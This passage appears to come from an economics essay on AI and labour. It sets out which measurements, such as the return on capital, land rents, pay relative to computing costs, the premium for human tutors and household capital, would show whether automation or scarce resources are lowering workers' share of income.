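The labour share falls in all these cases, so economists would need other figures to tell them apart. The return on capital is one of the most useful. If average wages fell while that return rose, and firms were spending less on tools for their employees, robots would be drawing capital away from people. If wages fell while the return on capital stayed normal and rents on land and minerals took a growing share of income, scarce natural resources would be the more likely cause.

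Restrepo's wage ceiling should appear first in occupations where AI can do the entire job. Pay in those occupations would settle near the full cost of the computing needed to replace a worker and would no longer move with output per worker. If pay stayed well above that cost for years while AI was readily available, that would imply that AI is not a close substitute for the people still employed.

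Economists can test the demand for human company in services, such as tutoring, where a machine offers equal quality. They can measure how much more customers pay for a person, and whether human providers' share of spending holds steady as incomes rise. If the premium is large but the share is shrinking, that demand would support a few well-paid providers but not a whole workforce.

Wage statistics cannot show whether people are becoming poorer overall. Judging that requires tracking how much capital the typical household owns before machines become cheap enough to take its members' jobs. This capital includes pension funds and any claim on public wealth.
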